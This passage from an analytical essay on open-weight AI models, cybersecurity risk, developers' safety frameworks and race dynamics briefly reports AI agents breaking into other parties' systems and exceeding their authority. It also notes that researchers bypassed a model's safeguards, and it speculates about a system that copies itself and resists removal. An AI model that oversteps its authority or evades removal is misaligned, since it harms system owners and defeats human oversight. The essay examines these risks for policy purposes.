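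| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 475 |
| 90% | 90 | 819 |
| 99% | 10 | 892 |

Better AI eventually favours the defender if repairs keep up, but it keeps helping the attacker if they don't. The open-source software that Anthropic scanned for Glasswing was closer to the last column, where repairs fall behind, because few of the findings led to patches. Large companies that scan and repair their own code are closer to the middle column, where repairs keep up.

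A safe leader can improve these numbers by giving its tools to defenders first. If defenders find and fix 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers can find only half, 50 usable flaws remain instead of 250. An attacker may need only one, so defenders still need backups and monitoring.

### When a single success is enough

Whether one leader's defences can protect everyone also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose unsafe followers make 100 separate attempts at serious harm, and the leader's defences block each one with the same probability.

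| Chance of blocking each attempt | Expected number of successful attacks | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

If society can recover from each attack, the middle column applies. Defences that block 99 per cent of attempts prevent 99 per cent of the damage, however careless the followers are. When one leader can afford to build and share such defences, containment is close to a best-shot good.

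If one success would be a catastrophe, only the last column matters, and the same defences leave a 63 per cent chance of disaster. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, the leader has to reduce the failure rate of its defences by another factor of 100. If most followers made their models safe and only ten attempts remained, the chance would fall to 10 per cent with no improvement in the leader's defences. When a single success would be catastrophic, containment is close to a weakest-link good, because one dangerous follower can undo what all the others have done.

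The calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent test of the defences. If all the followers tried the same attack, it would work for all of them or none, and the chance of disaster would be 1 per cent instead of 63. Followers that share methods and training data may be closer to this case, at least until one of them tries something new.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the catastrophic case in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and worries about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb simple enough for almost anyone to make. If millions of people could make one, somebody would use it, and everyone else's good intentions would not prevent the destruction. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually produce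 such a technology, and that civilisation will then probably be devastated unless it has become far better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating globally.

Nobody knows whether an unsafe AI model would be a black ball. GLM-5.3 clearly isn't one, because people have been running it since August. People can recover from most software attacks, so Alexander's reasoning fits them fairly well. It fits engineered pandemics much less well, since one release could spread worldwide. For a system that could copy itself across the internet and resist removal, the answer depends on whether defenders could find and shut down the copies faster than it made new ones.

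### Computing power and permission to act

The leader's greater computing power supports Alexander's argument. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used roughly eleven times as much training computation as Kimi K2.5. If that ratio held for all the resources the two sides could use, a leader that put everything into defence would withstand attacks as long as overcoming its defences took at least 9% of the resources it put into them. But a company also has to serve customers and train models. If it put a tenth of its resources into defence, that threshold would rise to 91%. Hostile users of an open-weight model could also pool their machines or take over other people's.

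A leading model with enough resources would still need permission to use them. Shutting down a dangerous model on someone else's computer usually means entering that computer without consent, which is a crime in most countries. A safe model should not do this on its own initiative, because staying within its authority is part of being safe. Jain complained that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authority. Somebody with legal authority therefore has to decide in advance when a model may act against another one, and on whose networks.

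Governments can also stop defenders from using the leading model. In June 2026, a US licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models, which also cut off any customers using them for defence. A similar order during an attack would leave defenders with only the models they had already downloaded.

### The leader's power

Aligning a model with its developer protects the public only if something also restrains the developer. A company that could contain every other AI system in the world could probably do much else with that power, and might favour its own customers, suppress competitors or help a government spy on its citizens. A perfectly obedient model would make this easier, because it would do what its owners wanted even when nobody else wanted it.

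Bostrom's remedies have the same drawback. Preventing every dangerous act might require constant surveillance and a very strong world authority, and he recognises that either could make tyranny more likely. If the world could recover from most attacks, these measures could easily do more harm than the attacks.

Alexander takes seriously the worry that people who only rent AI from large companies will become dependent on those companies. He considers open weights one way to avoid this, though not the only one, which is part of why he does not support banning open weights now.

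Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Fortune, 2026). His company benefits from open models, but he has a point. Less advanced models that anyone can run give people some protection if the leading model turns out to be unsafe, and people would lose that protection if the leading model suppressed every follower.

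Outside investigators offer another check. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's incident and published their own report. Anthropic arranged for METR to review its incidents, initially for eight weeks. Both developers agreed to this scrutiny after their models had broken into other people's systems. A leader powerful enough to contain all its rivals might be less willing to do so.

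## How developers adjust to one another's safety standards

Developers set their safety standards partly by watching one another. A careful developer may decide that its safeguards are no longer worth keeping if a rival publishes a capable model with weak ones. When a company tests a model unusually well, customers and governments may ask why its rivals do less. A frontier developer's safety work can therefore affect the safety of other companies' models as well as its own.

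### How small increases add up

The usual argument for relaxing a safeguard is that a release poses little marginal risk beyond what is already possible without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess this in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024). An analyst first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that an open model makes the threat worse, and asks how hard the extra risk would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps.

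The test is sensible for a single release. If a search engine already gives criminals the same instructions, withholding a model that repeats them protects hardly anyone and deprives hospitals and researchers of a useful tool. OpenAI reasoned this way when it released gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues thought the model might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer accepts a release that adds up to 10 per cent to the existing risk R₀. After n such releases the risk is

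Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 10%, then after eight releases it is about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) what it was at the start, even though no developer has broken its own rule. Developers published at least eight capable open-weight models in 2026 alone.

The real increase may be smaller. A model that only matches one already available gives attackers little they didn't already have, so it adds much less than 10 per cent to the risk. Defenders also improve. If they cut the risk by 5 per cent after each release, eight releases raise it by 42 per cent instead of 114. But the marginal-risk test doesn't require anyone to check that defenders are keeping up.

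Developers could stop increases in risk from compounding by measuring every release against a baseline from the same fixed date. They would then have to share a single allowance for added risk, which the first to publish might use up, and no voluntary test determines each developer's share.

The test can also become circular. Developer A relaxes its safeguards because Developer B is about to publish a comparable model, and B justifies publishing by pointing to A. Each correctly predicts what the other will do, yet both could have held back. Players in a weakest-link game get stuck at low effort in the same way.

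### What developers promise if a rival is careless

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Several of these frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

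Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw the new framework as part of a race to the bottom. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's could mean very little, because almost any safeguard is stronger than those of an open-weight model once people have removed its refusals. The condition about overall risk repeats the marginal-risk test, so a series of small increases in risk could each pass it.

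The clause also has a reasonable defence. A company that keeps an expensive safeguard after it stops preventing harm may lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. If OpenAI changes its standards under pressure, a public announcement at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and thinks some measures benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. When it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

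Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' models among its considerations when it assesses whether a model that could automate AI research is safe enough to deploy. This is sensible because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make losing control of one's own model any safer, though it may make refusing to help hackers less useful.

The framework is looser about the theft of model weights. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches that of other models with similar abilities, and the company decides which models are comparable. If one of those is an open-weight model, anyone can already download its weights, so the comparison could justify almost no security. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

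Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A new model would therefore not belong in that category if a public model already made the same catastrophe possible.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. From October 2024, its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause on its own.

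Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its commitments, which it will keep regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

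Anthropic makes some further promises about what it calls highly capable models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. What it promises depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
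| Every competitor with such a model has strong protections | To match or exceed them, and to delay if it cannot yet do so |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

An open-weight developer could easily create the situation in the bottom row. Because open-weight models are only months behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon have such a model. Its strictest promise may therefore never apply, even if the company is ahead.

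Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. It won't necessarily delay a model to do this, but the promise means a competitor can raise Anthropic's standards by inventing a better measure.

### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai, an open-weight developer, copied a precaution from closed developers with its model GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai planned to give a few launch partners access first and widen the group gradually. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI helped write Z.ai's risk framework and so has a stake in its success, but Z.ai did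 delay the weights.

Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control what people did with the model once the weights were public. The special tier for verified users had no purpose from August 28, when everyone could download the weights.

According to KIberblick, a German technology site, the licence for GLM-5.3 is close to the permissive MIT licence, but only the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the standard MIT terms. The one remaining condition is that a company offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year. This covers the largest cloud companies, which are also best able to watch for abuse. Small hosts and people who run private copies need no review, and criminals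 would ignore the licence anyway.

KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks, though Anthropic's researchers later bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

The delay may still have helped defenders a little. If people repair half of the exposed systems every two months, two extra weeks lower the number still exposed by about 15 per cent. A browser with weekly updates would get two more updates in that time.

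Z.ai's help to defenders may outlast its delay. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it launched a website listing more than 2,400 software flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai presented all this as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricting Mythos. A company can thus copy a competitor's safety work to compete, and maintainers benefit regardless of its motive.

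### How many open-weight developers have followed

Few other open-weight developers test their models to a comparable standard. The RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and proposed four evaluation practices suited to models that anyone can modify. Developers of only one family had carried out all four, and most had carried out none. Those that carried out none of the four may still have done other testing, and the review ended before GLM-5.3 came out.

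Özcan and colleagues found similar differences in 2025. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published rules for filtering users' requests but had published no further testing of dangerous abilities. One company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

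Developers of open-weight models have adopted some frontier methods more readily than others. Before anyone downloads a model, they can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its training data and have outsiders test it. OpenAI had outsiders review its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. METR (2025) examined whether OpenAI's method could show how dangerous hostile fine-tuning would make the model in biology, chemistry and hacking. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

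That kind of testing leaves the product unchanged, so a competitor has little reason to avoid it except the expense and the risk of an unwelcome result. But closed developers could perfect account bans and continuous monitoring without making a privately run copy of an open-weight model any safer.

Laws can spread a safety method to developers who would not have chosen it. When a frontier developer shows that a test is practical, it becomes easier for a legislature to require that test of everyone. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary European code written to help developers comply with the AI Act. The code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release, and it especially emphasizes precautions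 before publication for open-weight models.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the followers

A leading developer that slows down may also delay the followers that learn from it. If the leader delays by D months and a share m of that delay passes to the followers, they arrive mD months later and the lead shrinks by (1 − m)D months. If the followers depend entirely on copying, m is 1 and the lead doesn't change. If they make progress independently, m is 0 and the lead shrinks by the whole delay.

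What the leader delays also matters. In this example, the leading model is ready in month 0, and a comparable open-weight model would normally follow in month 5. Each measure lasts two months, and full imitators can learn only from a model that is on general sale.

| Measure | If followers imitate fully | If followers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Arrive in month 5; defenders get 5 months | Arrive in month 5; defenders get 5 months |
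| Stop training | Arrive in month 7; defenders get 5 months | Arrive in month 5; defenders get 3 months |
| Finish on time but admit only defenders at first | Arrive in month 7; defenders get 7 months | Arrive in month 5; defenders get 5 months |
| Finish on time but keep everyone out at first | Arrive in month 7; defenders get 5 months | Arrive in month 5; defenders get 3 months |

Giving access only to defenders gives them the most time if followers imitate, and leaves them no worse off if followers don't. Giving no one access has the same effect on defenders' head start as stopping training. However, a developer may need to stop training for another reason, such as a model that its own staff cannot control, and the table does not include the benefit of stopping in that case.

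Real followers fall between the two columns, because they combine imitation with their own experiments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in a large, varied set of simulated workspaces. AI agents built many of these workspaces, and separate grading agents checked the results. A company that can do this can improve without steady access to a rival's newest answers. But other developers also had the idea of training agents on long tasks, and closed developers' earlier successes had shown that it was worth pursuing.

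### The restrictions on Fable 5

The US government tried something close to the bottom row of the table in June 2026, though it may not have been aiming to slow Chinese developers. A licence requirement it imposed on June 12 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2 while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its two models.

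Uren (2026) argued that month in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over who should have Mythos irrelevant. He linked this to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

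The timing does not establish whether the restriction slowed followers. Z.ai must have finished most of its work on GLM-5.2 before June 12, so the order could not have delayed that model much. GLM-5.3 came out nine weeks after the order, and nobody knows whether it would have been better or arrived sooner if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. Z.ai evidently had some access to Fable 5 by August, because it reported Fable 5's score on Z.ai's own coding benchmark.

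Other closed models also remained available. Axios reported that OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and more permissive, and that the updated model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. When several companies are close to the frontier, holding one back delays progress at the frontier by at most its lead over the next company. A security researcher told Axios that he used frontier models to see which new abilities were coming, and worried that restrictions would leave defenders less able to prepare.

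### A model of the race

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines the temptation to cut corners on safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

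A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The follower's expected payoff from doing so is therefore just under s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

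(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

So Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking the follower, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (e) is 0.5 and the lead (Δ) is 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead falls to 0.2, the highest such level drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. If enmity then falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

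This supports Anthropic's reluctance to promise a long pause while rivals carry on, since pausing alone would use up the lead that allows it to be cautious. It also gives developers a reason to be less hostile to one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about everyone's capabilities. The second finding complicates safety testing, because companies can use the same benchmark scores that alert governments to risks to see how close their rivals are.

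Other researchers have questioned how well a race describes the industry. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) that customers, courts and regulators can all make an unsafe product costly, so safety is not purely a disadvantage. They also thought developers could cooperate if they had good reason to trust one another. "To Regulate or Not" (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that teams that ignore safety tend to win a short race, but that regulation improves the outcome only under certain conditions. In a long race, strict rules sometimes stop teams from taking worthwhile risks.

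The race model also fits open-weight models badly because it assumes that the race ends when one developer wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In hacking, the race continues after a careful leader wins, and a follower that arrives five months later can still do damage. The formula is more relevant to a contest over AI that can improve itself, where the first developer to succeed might leave the others behind.

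### The dispute over limits in 2026

Opponents of limits on open weights agree with supporters of some limits on more of the facts than either side's public statements suggest. Microsoft's letter of July 24 began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined later, but Anthropic did not. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which can be breached or fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

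The letter asks governments to pay for shared data and testing tools, widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". It defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for targeted laws against unlawful copying. Its strongest point is that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, as the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic confirm. A closed developer can at least withdraw a faulty model, though.

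OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window* on August 17, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He expected the next open-weight release to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had been giving its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, but open-weight models were just a few months behind. Brockman urged companies to scan their systems with AI at once, fix what they found and build security checks into everyday programming, but he did not ask for a ban.

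For example, Brockman had an OpenAI model inspect his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then fixed them in about an hour. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, though he also tells readers to consider competitors' tools. OpenAI's signing of the letter is consistent with its warning, because a company can oppose a ban and still think that open-weight models will soon make attacks worse.

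Proposals to limit open-weight releases mostly stop short of a ban. Tech Policy Press published an argument that the US government's reviews of AI risk should cover open-weight models, and that developers should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer may publish more after showing that the risks are under control. Both proposals would stop judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, and would use a standard that doesn't fall when a rival releases an unsafe model. The drawback is that a law-abiding developer might have to withhold a model when a comparable one is already on the internet.

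AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open models should be allowed to compete at the frontier, because if the best models are always closed, everyone who needs them must rent them from a few companies. It recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the evidence is good and less burdensome remedies won't work. It says uncertain liability and licensing proposals discourage open developers, who can't control how their models are used after release. It also points out that banks, DNA suppliers and other businesses can block harm outside the model.

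When the essay appeared in August 2025, its claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was easier to defend. The hacking results of 2026 have weakened that claim, but not the worry about dependence on a few companies. Even this essay says that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with institutes such as CAISI and AISI, and require developers to document why they decided to publish. RAND's review suggests that such a rule would change a lot, because so few open-weight developers met its standard voluntarily.

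Scott Alexander would wait before imposing limits, since he expects governments to react to a small disaster before a large one happens. In Astral Codex Ten, he adds that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and that a campaign for a ban would use up their political influence and fail. He takes some comfort from the poor record of most bioterrorists, since the median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks killed no one.

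A ban after the first incident would leave every existing copy in use, so it would come too late if those copies could already do something much worse. Waiting for an incident before imposing a ban is therefore safer when the risk is hacking than when it is a pandemic.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models is unclear. It supports those without dangerous capabilities, but Alexander observes that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If Anthropic applied its condition strictly, it might soon support only the weaker models.

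On August 14, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban by September. An American ban could not have made Z.ai withhold its weights. It could have stopped American cloud companies from hosting them, but that would have removed a convenient service for ordinary businesses while private copies kept running.
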